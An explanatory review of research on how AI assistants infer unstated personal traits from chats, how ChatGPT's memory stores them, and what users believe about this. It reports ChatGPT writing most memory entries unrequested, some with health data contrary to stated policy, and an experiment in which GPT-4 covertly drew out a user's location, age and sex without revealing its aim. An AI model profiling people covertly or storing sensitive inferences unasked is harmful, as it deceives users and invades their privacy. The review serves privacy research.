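# Do people understand what AI assistants can infer about them?

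## How an assistant gets from a person's data to conclusions about them

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. They run on large language models, statistical models that developers train on vast amounts of text until they can reply fittingly to almost any text. People bring assistants their work problems, medical worries and family quarrels, and some now also connect their email, calendars, photos and files. An assistant can draw inferences from this material, meaning conclusions about a person that the person never stated. Privacy researchers have measured how accurate these inferences are. More recently, they have begun to study whether users know about them, since a user who agrees to share data may have little idea of what an assistant can infer from it.

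*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a worker who asks an assistant to help her write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. She does not mention her position, how she gets on with her manager or what is wrong with her. A language model can still make a plausible guess at each, because its training text contains a great deal about how workplaces run and how people in them write to one another. An apologetic email that offers to finish a task from bed might suggest a junior job and a demanding boss. That guess might be wrong, since some senior people apologise a lot.

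### From text to observation, and from observation to inference

Monteiro and colleagues split the process into two steps. First, the system extracts facts stated in the user's messages, called observations. In their worked version of the example, Alice wants help editing a sick-leave note, mentions that she woke up with a fever again, and says she can send a client handoff that night. The system records each of these separately, with a link back to the message. Second, a model uses these observations and related ones from earlier chats to propose statements that go beyond them. Here it proposes that Alice may feel pressure to work while ill, with a confidence score of 78%, and that she may have an ongoing health problem, which seems to be based largely on the word "again".

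Very little of what the second step needs is in the email itself. As Monteiro and colleagues put it, the text and the attribute share little information, and the model makes up the difference from general knowledge and from how attributes are distributed in the population. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of this:

P(attribute | observations) ∝ P(observations | attribute) × P(attribute)

The last term is how common the attribute is in the population, and the term before it is how often people with that attribute write this sort of thing. The formula helps explain why a language model's guesses tend to be accurate for people who resemble the typical case and inaccurate for people who do not, even though the model does not explicitly work through it.

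*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives an older example. In a comment on the discussion site Reddit, the writer complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the writer was in Melbourne by combining the comment with background knowledge that this traffic manoeuvre is common there.

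Deleting names therefore does less than one might hope. Staab and colleagues ran their collection of Reddit comments through a Microsoft anonymisation tool, which put an asterisk in place of every location, person, organisation, date, age, number and currency that it recognised. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for text without place names. The researchers had also scored each attribute from 1 to 5 for how hard a human reader found it to work out. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% at level 1, where the text more or less states the attribute, but only from 78% to 64% at level 3, where a reader has to reason. Anonymisation removes explicit details but leaves dialect, topics and turns of phrase, which a model can still interpret using its general knowledge.

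For a related reason, deleting a stored fact doesn't prevent an assistant from inferring it again. Suppose Alice deletes a note about her sick leave from the assistant's settings. The chat and a question she asked about antibiotics the week before may remain, and the assistant can reach the same conclusion from those. It can also make inferences from data other than chats, such as a calendar or a phone's location history.

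### How accurate the inferences are

The usual starting point is a study by Staab and colleagues, who spent about 112 hours labelling 520 public Reddit profiles by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took about a 240th of the time.

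The 85.5% is how often GPT-4 agreed with researchers who had carefully read the same profiles, not with the writers' own answers. The researchers kept only the labels they felt at least quite certain of, which left 1,066 of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 people). The figure therefore covers only attributes that a patient human could work out, and the rate for the other three quarters is unknown. Staab and colleagues also count plain extraction as inference, and about a quarter of their original labels were at the easiest level, so the figure doesn't isolate the accuracy of the second step.

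Newer systems score about the same on similar material. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) turned each user's posts into a graph of linked facts and had a model predict attributes from it. The system reached 86.7% on SynthPAI, a benchmark of synthetic online comments, and 84.6% on PANDORA, a collection of Reddit posts. Its advance is in citing specific evidence for its predictions, which it did for more than 98% of them. When the researchers removed the cited posts, success fell substantially more than when they removed the same number at random. This is somewhat at odds with the failure of anonymisation, since a user could apparently weaken an inference by removing a few posts, but the user would first have to learn which ones to remove.

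*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides better evidence about conversations with an assistant than studies of Reddit comments do. It uses complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who reported their own age and country so that the researchers could check guesses against them. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. The researchers removed the messages in which people declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model from Meta, to make guesses about the users from the remaining messages. The scores below are weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a guess is right with how many of the true cases the model finds.

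| Attribute | Always guessing the most common answer | Conventional classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model was hardly better than the older technique at inferring age. Its score for country is partly due to language, since a message history in Portuguese points strongly to Brazil. When the model inferred country or gender correctly, it typically needed no more than the first 5% of a user's messages.

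Its mistakes followed a pattern. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found the same few assumptions repeatedly. The model took technical topics as a sign that a user was a man, technical skill or fluent English as a sign that they were in the United States or Britain, and contemporary interests as a sign that they were young. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, placed only 53% of the Pakistani users in Pakistan, and identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Such users face a different privacy risk, because a system that tailors answers or advertisements can act on a wrong guess as readily as on a right one.

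Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian users. Chats gave the best guesses for age, education and voting preference, while search queries did better for gender, religion and income. The researchers tested each source separately, so their results do not show how much an assistant would gain from reading all of them together.

Personality is harder to infer than country or gender. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 people and trained text classifiers to sort each person into one of three classes on each of five standard traits. The classifiers used RoBERTa, a model much smaller than those behind current assistants, and beat chance in multiple cases but not all. Extraversion gave one of the clearer results, with chats about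 relationships and personal reflection raising accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline. Desmarais (2026), in the Euronews article *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports a top accuracy of 61% and says agreeableness and emotional stability were easier to predict, while conscientiousness was the hardest. Random guessing among three equally common classes would be right a third of the time. Longer chat histories improved accuracy. The researchers judged the risk to any individual to be small but were more concerned about large-scale manipulation.

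How accurately an assistant infers personal traits also depends on how it behaves. In the experiments in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), the correlation between inferred and self-reported traits averaged 0.44 when the researchers had told the chatbot to find out about the user's personality, but only 0.13 when it served as an ordinary assistant. In a simulation, Staab and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4 to draw out a user's location, age and sex through friendly conversation without revealing that aim. Another copy played the user and was told not to reveal any of these details. The first copy inferred them correctly 59% of the time.

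### What a system could infer, what it stores and what it uses

Most of these experiments measure what a system could infer if asked. They do not show that ChatGPT draws the same conclusions in daily use, or that it keeps them. A person's derived profile is the set of inferences that a system holds or could produce about them, and much of it may never exist as a record. A system could use Alice's chat to guess about her health for as long as the chat exists, even if none ever does.

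AI companies use "memory" to mean the facts or summaries about a user that an assistant keeps and reuses in later conversations. Memory may hold observations (Alice asked for sick leave on Tuesday) as well as inferences (Alice has a chronic illness). An assistant may store a note for months without using it, then draw on it in an answer about another subject. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, gives the example of a detail that someone shares while asking for dinner ideas, which the assistant later uses, without saying so, when the same person wants help with work or money.

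Whether such inferences are objectionable depends partly on where the information goes. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Those norms depend on the type of information, the social context, the recipient and the terms under which the information is passed on. Alice may well accept an assistant that guesses she has flu and adjusts the tone of her email, but passing the same guess to an advertiser would breach the norms under which she wrote the email.

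### What auditors found in ChatGPT's memory

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 regular ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe and the United States. The users had obtained copies of their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and donated them. The exported logs record each time ChatGPT wrote a memory, so the researchers could match entries to the messages just before them.

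They found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a request from the user. They searched the preceding messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", and only 84 messages contained one. A keyword search will miss some indirect requests, but later audits support the same conclusion. The figure doesn't show how many entries are inferences, because an unrequested entry can still repeat exactly what the user wrote.

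Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to label the entries. It marked 28% as containing personal data under the GDPR and 7% as containing kinds of data the law specially protects, such as health or religion. Of the participants, 54% had at least one entry with specially protected data, and 35% had something about their health in memory. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information proactively. The 28% figure is uncertain, because when two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model agreed with them only 74% of the time on the legal categories. The GDPR also defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which on a strict reading could cover nearly everything in a named user's memory.

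The audit's most quoted result may be that 52% of memory entries contained psychological information. Dash and colleagues sorted entries by a scheme from psychology that covers emotions, desires, intentions, beliefs and other mental states. Some entries were intimate, such as a note on a user's fear of failure in career decisions. But 73% of the psychological entries recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded emotions. The result therefore shows that about half of the entries touched on what users want or think, which is a weaker claim than saying that half were psychological assessments.

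Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories are grounded in what users said, but this figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, which included earlier memory entries. The overlap was 63% with the user's own messages in the same conversation and 47% with the single message that triggered the memory. In another test, which distinguishes observation from inference more directly, GPT-4o judged 77% of entries to be direct statements or paraphrases, 14% to be logical inferences, and 9% to have weak support or none. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. ChatGPT's memory at that time was therefore mostly observation, with inference in perhaps one entry in five.

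The set of stored memories could also have been far larger. Fewer than one in ten of the 22,971 user messages in the source conversations led to a memory. Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's memory, applied them to the remaining messages, and found more sensitive material. They therefore proposed a tool that warns users before they send a revealing message.

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (September 2026), Zaman and Hoque examined health information in the donated histories of the same 1,057 users whom Zaman and Garimella had studied. Their model found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations and in 41% of 7,051 memory records, and users had explicitly asked for under 5% of those records. The share was higher in memory, but 62% of the health entries there fell into a category for details such as age, gender or occupation that people give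 as background to a medical question. The same model scored 82% of all memory records as carrying no privacy risk, so at least 1,600 of the 2,899 records that it counted as health disclosures must have received that score. The share with high or extreme risk was 3.6% in both conversations and memory.

Zaman and Hoque also argue that an assistant's memory can record passing complaints as lasting traits. A question about a cough becomes a note that the user has a persistent cough, and Alice's fever could be recorded in the same way. This is plausible and would matter a good deal, since an observation would become an inference without anyone noticing. However, they illustrate it with selected examples and do not count how often it happens.

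A rougher analysis by Garimella covers 12,112 memories from the 766 users in this group who had any. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. By this count, users had asked for 0.6% of the memories. More than a quarter of the users had memories that identified other people, such as children, spouses and colleagues, who had no say in it. Garimella did the work in a few hours with AI tools and warns that the results may contain errors.

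### How memory works now

OpenAI has since rebuilt the system that the audits describe. Its June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes three stages in the development of ChatGPT's memory. Saved memories arrived in April 2024 as short notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on past chats outside the saved list. The June 2026 version makes that process the basis of memory. It combines material from many conversations, revises it over time (a planned trip becomes a past one), and picks up context without the user having to ask it to remember. OpenAI released it first to paying users in the United States, with other countries and free accounts to follow.

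Zaman and Hoque's data ends in February 2026, and both their study and that of Dash and colleagues counted notes that ChatGPT wrote during conversations. Their figures for content and grounding may not hold for the new system. Because it combines many chats, it has more room for inference than a system that writes a note after a single message, so the share of inferences could well have risen, but these audits did not measure that. If anything, the evidence that memories form without a request is now stronger, because OpenAI presents this as a feature. In mid-2026, however, OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* still described saved memories as details that users have "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember.

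ChatGPT users can now see more of what it stores and uses about them. A memory summary page gives an overview of what ChatGPT has gathered and lets them correct it. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a separate feature that lists the information ChatGPT used to personalise a particular answer. Neither shows everything ChatGPT could infer, and the summary may not even cover everything in storage. Someone who answered chiemi_baba's question *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* on OpenAI's user forum took the company's guidance to mean that the summary can omit some memories.

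According to OpenAI's guidance, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. To clear a piece of information, a user has to delete the saved memory and the original chat, then remove the information from the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

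## What people believe about how inference works

An assistant's privacy settings are most useful to someone who knows roughly what the assistant does with their data. Researchers call a person's beliefs about how a system behaves a mental model. Even a wrong mental model can guide what the person shares, deletes and worries about.

### Inference before chatbots

*Intuitions, Analytics, and Killing Ants* (Warshaw, Taft and Woodruff, 2016) introduced the term "inference literacy" for people's beliefs, right or wrong, about how companies draw conclusions from their data. Between July and September 2015, the researchers, who all worked at Google, interviewed 21 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area who had finished high school but had no further qualification. The interviewer asked each person to talk through what companies would try to figure out from their online activity that day, and later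 what a social media company could work out about someone beyond what that person had told it. Only two of the 21 had heard of machine learning.

Eight of them pictured something like old-fashioned market research. They thought a company learns about people through surveys, forms and public records, and that an employee then applies common sense to the answers. Several called this stereotyping and thought it was wrong. They believed a company could use someone's age or ethnicity to guess what they would buy, but many doubted that it could guess age or ethnicity from what someone bought. "How could you figure out me by the things I look at?" one asked. People with this mental model would see keeping quiet as an effective defence, because they would assume that a company that gets no answer about someone's ethnicity doesn't know it.

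Another eleven pictured data mining, in which companies track clicks, purchases and videos, and computers process the results. This is closer to how companies worked, but these people mostly expected obvious conclusions, such as that someone who liked a song would like similar ones. One man thought companies couldn't collect data or make inferences about him while he was signed out. Others imagined employees checking each of the computer's guesses. These eleven were also more confident, and the most confident people often resisted changing their minds during the short lesson after the interview. The remaining two participants thought companies could not or would not collect data about individuals.

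Few people in either group believed that companies could make deeply personal inferences. Most pictured inference as a single step from one fact to another, obviously related fact, so they overlooked how a system can combine many weak clues. If Alice thought this way, she might check her sick-leave email for statements about her health and find nothing serious, but she probably wouldn't think of her earlier question about antibiotics.

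Language models have made some of these beliefs more accurate than they were in 2015. One woman in the market research group explained how a company might discover a trait that someone had kept private: "I think they could, 'cause I could." Warshaw and colleagues treated this as a misunderstanding, because the systems of the time relied on statistical patterns that no person would notice. But assuming that an assistant can infer what a person could is a decent rule of thumb, because GPT-4 usually agreed with careful human readers in the tests by Staab and colleagues. The complaint about stereotyping also holds up fairly well, given the assumptions about gender and nationality that Zaman and Garimella found in a language model's explanations, but the belief that withholding direct answers is enough to keep a trait private holds up much less well.

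The study was small and included nobody with a degree, so it can't show how common either mental model was among Americans. Almost everyone with a household income above $45,000 was in the data mining group, which suggests that these beliefs vary with people's circumstances. Warshaw and colleagues had no evidence that the misconceptions led anyone to behave in harmful ways.

Seeing real inferences does not necessarily correct a person's mistaken idea of how inference works. In *I Have a Narrow Thought Process* (2020), participants looked at a platform's inferences about them. When one seemed implausible, they explained it as being about a family member, out of date, or true of anyone with similar demographics. Some of these explanations may have been right, but they also let people keep believing that inference is simple.

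### How users think a chatbot produces its answers

For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 18 of whom used ChatGPT. Participants brought conversations they considered personal and drew diagrams of how they thought the chatbot turned a message into a reply and how the company used messages to improve its service. The interviewers then explained how the system really worked.

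Eight participants thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine that picks out keywords, looks them up on the internet or in a database, and combines what it finds. Four had only a vague idea of a message going in and an answer coming out, which one of them described as "some kinds of magic". Six, all with technical backgrounds, understood that a trained model generates the reply word by word.

The search-engine model is less wrong now that many assistants do search the web, but it is still misleading about inference. If a chatbot only looks things up, it can know about a person only what someone has already recorded, so a user who believes this has no reason to think that their phrasing might give away their age or home city. Zhang, Yao and colleagues did not test this consequence of the belief.

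They did find consequences for a different risk called memorisation, in which a model repeats personal details from its training data to other users. Eight participants believed the company used their messages only to judge whether a reply had been good. One of them could not see how the zip code in her prompt could affect later answers. Ten others realised their messages could become training data, though two thought they were training a personal model that nobody else used. Only three of the 19 brought up memorisation before the interviewers did, and most of the rest remained unconcerned after hearing about it. Many said they hadn't shared anything sensitive, or that nobody could connect the information to them.

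Fifteen of the 19 had tried to protect themselves by editing what they typed, for example by leaving out names or numbers, inventing details, or asking only general questions. These edits are a sensible protection against leaks, but they protect less against inference, as the anonymisation test by Staab and colleagues showed.

### Where users think their data goes

Assistants increasingly pass data to other services, and people also have beliefs about where that data goes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, for *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*. Each participant used a fake identity to go through most of the steps of booking a New York hotel, once with Gemini, which used Google Hotels, and once with ChatGPT, which used the travel company Expedia. They then drew where they thought the data had gone.

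For Gemini, the drawings showed four different ideas of the chatbot's role:

- Four people saw Gemini as the main actor, which collected their details and passed them to Google.
- Four saw it as a window through which they dealt with Google.
- Four thought that Gemini and Google were the same thing.
- Nine saw it as an agent that dealt directly with the hotel service, and left Google as a company out of the picture.

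All 21 people had the agent model of ChatGPT, in which data goes from the user to the chatbot and then to Expedia. None of them included OpenAI in this flow. This omission matters because OpenAI runs the model and holds the conversation, so it is better placed than Expedia to infer things from what the user wrote.

Twenty participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, compared with five for ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suggest that the familiar Expedia logo made it easier for people to understand what was happening, whereas Google's services were hard to tell apart. The task may also have contributed, since Gemini appeared to complete the booking itself while ChatGPT sent people to Expedia for the last step. Some participants already distrusted Google. The researchers consider all four mental models incomplete or inaccurate, including the one that made people feel safest.

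### What users think an assistant remembers

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese participants aged 19 to 27, many of them students, by video call. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up stored material and adds it to the prompt. The researchers used ChatGPT's memory as the main example and found four mental models.

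Some participants thought that memory lasts only for a single chat. This was true of ChatGPT before it had saved memories, so some of them may have had an outdated belief. This belief leads people to open a new chat when they want the assistant to start afresh, and the researchers argue that it could also encourage them to share sensitive details because they expect these to disappear. Other participants thought that memory meant adding their chats to the model's training data, and one worried about this from the start.

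In a third mental model, the system selects and summarises information. One software engineer described an assistant that analyses a conversation, extracts the points worth remembering and stores them separately, which is close to how ChatGPT's saved memories worked. Many participants, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature, said they did not know how memory worked. Zhang, Ma and colleagues do not report how many people held each view.

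*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes three sources of information that a chatbot can draw on: the model's weights, which stay fixed during ordinary use; the text in the current prompt; and the logs, profiles and files that the product stores separately and feeds back into prompts. People who think that memory ends with the chat consider only the current prompt, while people who equate memory with training consider only the weights. Both groups overlook the separate store, where a company would most naturally keep any profile it infers about a user.

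Claims about what the typical user believes conflict. Zaman and Hoque write that most users assume that what they disclose stays within one chat, but they take this from earlier work and did not measure it. According to *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), a recent study by Chen and colleagues found that users of ChatGPT's memory see it as never forgetting, and that most were surprised when they learned what it had kept. The two groups of users may have differed, or they may have used different versions of the product. Without a representative survey, it seems unwise to call either belief the majority view.

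### What users expect from opting out and deleting

*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 adults in the United Kingdom who used a chatbot at least once a month. About 70% had a university degree. The researchers showed participants settings screens from a fictional chatbot and asked what each control would do.

On opting out of model training, 54% correctly answered that the company would stop using their data for future training but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would also lose what it had learned from their data. The remaining 10% thought the setting would do nothing.

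Respondents were more optimistic about deletion. If they deleted all their chats, 88% expected the company to erase them permanently within days, and most of these expected it immediately. OpenAI normally keeps deleted chats for 30 days. Some 43% also expected that within days the model would lose the patterns it had learned from the chats, while 47% said this would never happen. "Never" is the more realistic answer, because removing one person's data from a trained model is very difficult and companies do not do it at any scale. Answers about deleting a whole account were similar.

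Many people overestimated the effect of deleting chats, which was also the most common protective step in the survey, although only 31% had done it. Just 29% knew they could opt out of training, and 7% had done so.

Other users doubt that deletion works. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) studied women seeking information on sexual and reproductive health. Participants suspected that companies kept backups of data after being asked to delete it. The women rarely used the privacy settings and relied mostly on withholding details such as their health information or location. Even if a user withholds their location, the company can usually estimate it from their IP address, the number that identifies their internet connection.

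Malki and colleagues asked about chats, accounts and trained models, but not about an assistant's memory or its inferences. Their results do not show what people expect to happen to an assistant's conclusion about their health when they delete the chat it came from.

### Whether people overlook inference

People may worry about companies collecting and storing their data but overlook what companies could work out from it. Much of the evidence for this is that participants said little about inference, which may be because the interviewers didn't ask about it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues asked about storage, training and memorisation, and Wang and colleagues asked how chatbots used people's data and where it went.

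One of Zhang and Yao's participants was uncomfortable with other people sharing her data because of the "judgment" an AI might make about her. One of Wang's participants expected chatbots to gather information about what she watched, what she ate and perhaps her gender identity and sexual orientation. She described this as gathering, but a chatbot would often have to infer such things. People may therefore expect a system to reach personal conclusions about them and still call it data collection. A researcher who sorts their answers into concerns about collection and concerns about inference could then miscount.

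Three of the studies covered inference directly, with different results. In 2015 Warshaw and colleagues found that few people expected inferences to be deeply personal. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found participants who took inference for granted. One was certain that a chatbot could infer his profession from his questions, and another compared being the subject of such inferences to "running naked". Two worried that it could infer their location. One of them believed that its memory ended with the chat, and the other did not know how its memory worked, so people can evidently worry about what a chatbot infers without understanding how it stores data.

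The survey by Malki and colleagues allows a more direct comparison. Respondents read descriptions of ten scenarios and said whether they thought each was possible, whether they had heard of it before, and how concerned they were about it. Five of the scenarios appear below.

| Scenario | Thought it possible | Had heard of it before | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 99% | 76% | 9% |
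| The company's staff read chats | 91% | 40% | 25% |
| Advertisers buy insights about a user's health drawn from chats | 92% | 39% | 52% |
| Credit agencies buy predictions of a user's financial behaviour drawn from chats | 80% | 20% | 59% |
| A cyberattack leaks chats, names and email addresses | 94% | 52% | 63% |

People were much more concerned about the two scenarios involving inference than about training or staff reading their chats. They had often not come across these two scenarios before, especially the financial one. So it is fair to say people "overlook" inference if that means many don't think about it until someone mentions it, but not if it means they don't care. Both scenarios also involve selling the conclusions to someone who could use them against the person, so the survey can't separate concern about the inference from concern about the sale. People can also easily agree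 that something is possible when a questionnaire has just described it.

The answers to open questions are less affected by this. Among the 151 people who gave usable answers about privacy challenges and possible solutions, only seven mentioned inferences or profiles as a concern unprompted, and only five mentioned storage and retention. Sharing with unauthorised parties came up 14 times.

Direct evidence on this is recent. *Beyond PII* (2025) tested whether people can predict what a model will infer from a text, and describes itself as the first study of how users perceive inferences about unstated attributes. Monteiro and colleagues note that earlier research on helping users understand and manage chatbot privacy had focused on memory. In an earlier experiment with 746 people, *Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance* (2023), Rader studied whether social norms affect people's choices about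 using technologies that can infer things they might not want to disclose, rather than how they think these technologies work.

### Whether beliefs have changed since 2016

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2015 interviews with a comparable group, so only rough comparisons with later studies are possible. Few participants in those interviews expected deeply personal inferences, whereas 92% of the British users in 2025 thought a company could derive health insights from chats and sell them. The difference probably reflects some real change in awareness, but part of it must come from the method, since Warshaw and colleagues asked people to come up with inferences themselves.

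Education may also explain part of the difference. None of the 2015 participants had a degree, while most of the British users did. In the British survey, the odds of having heard of model training were about a fifth as high for people with a high school education as for people with a bachelor's degree. A survey of chatbot users with less education might produce results closer to those from 2015.

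In 2015, one participant thought that companies could figure out only the information he or she typed in. The same belief appeared a decade later, when 67 of the British users recommended individual precautions, mostly limiting what one shares, and most were confident that their own efforts were adequate. A few were less sure, including one who suspected that people reveal things through simple prompts without realising it.

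## How well people predict and prevent inferences from what they write

Watching what they type protects people only if they can tell which words reveal personal information and how to change them. *Beyond PII*, by Synthia Wang, Nina Taft, Sai Teja Peddinti and Nick Feamster, tested both abilities. In June and July 2025, the researchers surveyed 240 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

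Each participant read four short comments and imagined having typed them to a chatbot. For each comment, they rated how likely the chatbot was to figure out each of Staab and colleagues' eight attributes, such as location and occupation. The survey then showed the one attribute that the researchers considered inferable. Participants said how concerned they were about including the comment in a chat, and tried to rewrite it to keep its meaning but prevent a language model from inferring the attribute.

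The comments came from SynthPAI, the benchmark Khan and colleagues also used. A language model wrote them in the voices of invented people, so the dataset records each writer's "true" attributes. The researchers chose 32 comments, four for each attribute, and preferred those that revealed only one. Each comment received about 30 of the 960 responses.

### How often people spotted an inference

A rating of "likely" or "very likely" counted as a prediction that the chatbot could infer the attribute. A participant's score was the share of the four inferable attributes they rated this way. Someone who chose ratings at random would score 0.40 on average, because two of the five ratings counted as a prediction. Participants averaged 0.48.

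Only 8% spotted all four inferable attributes, though that is more than the roughly 3% that random ratings would produce. Another 14% spotted none, close to the roughly 13% expected by chance.

People spotted location most often, at 67% of the time, followed by relationship status at more than 60%. Age, sex, education, income and place of birth fell between 42% and 50%. Occupation came last at 21%, well below the rate for random ratings, so most people must have thought that a chatbot could not infer it or had no opinion. In one occupation comment, the writer says that "folks respected me driving them around more", and the inference is that they drive a taxi. The ranking is fairly uncertain because it is based on four comments per attribute, and the four about occupation may have been harder than the rest.

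Scores did not differ detectably by age, gender, education or how often people used chatbots. The survey is weak evidence about the effect of education, and about people like those Warshaw and colleagues interviewed in 2015, because about three quarters of the sample had at least a four-year degree and only about 23 people had gone no further than high school. The result for chatbot use is more informative, because 36% of the sample used chatbots daily and 22% used them a few times a month or less. Using a chatbot often does not seem to teach people what it can infer, which is unsurprising, since assistants rarely tell users what they have guessed about them. The researchers also asked whether people had known beforehand that a chatbot could figure out things they hadn't stated, but did not publish a comparison of scores between those who had known and those who hadn't.

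### Inferences people expected that were not supposed to be possible

Participants also thought the chatbot was likely to infer many attributes that the researchers counted as impossible. Between 5% and 57% of participants made this error, depending on which attribute the comment revealed and which one they were rating. When a comment revealed the writer's place of birth, people most often expected the chatbot to infer the writer's current location. This confusion is understandable, since a comment about a childhood dish could suggest either.

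When a comment revealed occupation, people expected a chatbot to infer age more often than any other attribute. The researchers found this hard to explain, but part of the explanation may be that the taxi driver's comment begins "Turning 30 was chill for me". People who expected a chatbot to infer that writer's age had good reason to, but were marked wrong. Another comment mentions "my wife" and was scored as revealing only relationship status, although a guess that the writer is a man would usually be right. Some of the overestimates were therefore reasonable predictions, and people were probably somewhat better at this task than the results suggest.

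Conversely, some attributes that count as inferable have little support in the text. The expected inference from "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!" is that the writer is single, and from a remark that lighter materials would have improved kites "back then", that the writer is 50. A participant who rated these inferences as unlikely may have judged the text sensibly but misjudged the model, which can pick the most probable answer even when the evidence is weak. People who judge a message by what it proves will therefore underestimate what a chatbot might infer from it, including inferences that rest on stereotypes.

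### How much better than guessing

The simple score has an obvious weakness, which is that someone who rates every attribute as "likely" gets a perfect 1. The researchers therefore also calculated a weighted score, which gives half its marks for the inferable attribute and half for the seven others:

weighted score = ½ × (1 if the person spotted the inferable attribute, otherwise 0) + ½ × (number of the other seven rated "unlikely" or "very unlikely" ÷ 7)

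Suppose someone reads a comment about a ghost in a Munich palace, from which a model can infer location. They rate location, age and place of birth as "likely", education as "neutral", and the remaining four attributes as "unlikely". They earn half a mark for location and four sevenths of the other half for the four attributes they rated unlikely, for a score of ½ + ½ × 4/7, or about 0.79. If they had rated location as unlikely and everything else the same way, they would have scored about 0.29.

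The mean weighted score was 0.58, which the researchers describe as 45% higher than the 0.40 expected from random ratings. That comparison is too generous, because someone rating at random chooses "neutral" a fifth of the time, and the formula counts "neutral" as wrong whether or not the attribute can be inferred. A person who rates all eight attributes "unlikely" without reading the comment misses the one that can be inferred but gets the other seven right, and so scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 7/7 = 0.50. Rating everything "likely" also scores 0.50, and the participants' mean is only 16% higher than that.

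A fair baseline could also be lower than 0.50, because participants could choose "neutral" and lost marks when they did. Someone with no insight would score lower the more often they chose "neutral", and the researchers do not report how often participants chose it.

Combining the two averages gives a better measure of people's ability. If the mean weighted score was 0.58 and people spotted 48% of the inferable attributes, they must have rated about 68% of the others as unlikely and at most 32% as likely. People were therefore at least 16 percentage points more likely to expect an inference when it was possible than when it was not. This shows some insight, but not enough to rely on. Only 67 participants (28%) rated all eight attributes correctly for even one comment, and nobody did so for all four.

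### Concern after learning what a model could infer

After participants learned from the survey which attributes could be inferred, 28% were not at all concerned about any of their four attributes, and 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four. So 72% were at least slightly concerned about one or more, although the figure in the paper's discussion is almost half. Levels of concern were similar for all eight attributes, including income and sex.

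The researchers regard these figures as a lower bound, because the comments described invented strangers and people tend to care more about their own information. This is plausible, but the survey had also just drawn participants' attention to a privacy risk, which could have raised their concern above its everyday level. In a pilot with 30 people, the researchers asked about concern before and after revealing the inference. They dropped the earlier question because they could not separate the effect of learning the inference from the effect of people's wrong guesses.

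### How often rewriting blocked the inference

The researchers gave each rewrite to a language model and checked whether it could still infer the attribute. Participants' rewrites blocked the inference in 28% of cases, even though the survey had told them which attribute to hide. ChatGPT, given the same comments and attributes with a simple prompt, blocked it in 50%.

The researchers also tested Rescriber, a tool that detects personal information in a message and offers to replace it with a placeholder or a more general phrase. It detected something in 78% of the 32 comments. Among these 25 comments, placeholders blocked 24% of inferences (about six) and general phrases blocked 12% (about three). If the comments in which it found nothing count as failures, the rates fall to about 19% and 9%. Its developers built it to remove explicit details such as names, so the test mainly confirms that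 removing these does little to prevent inference, as Staab and colleagues found with Microsoft's anonymisation tool. The comparison between people and Rescriber is less reliable because the sample is so small that one more success would have brought placeholders level with the participants.

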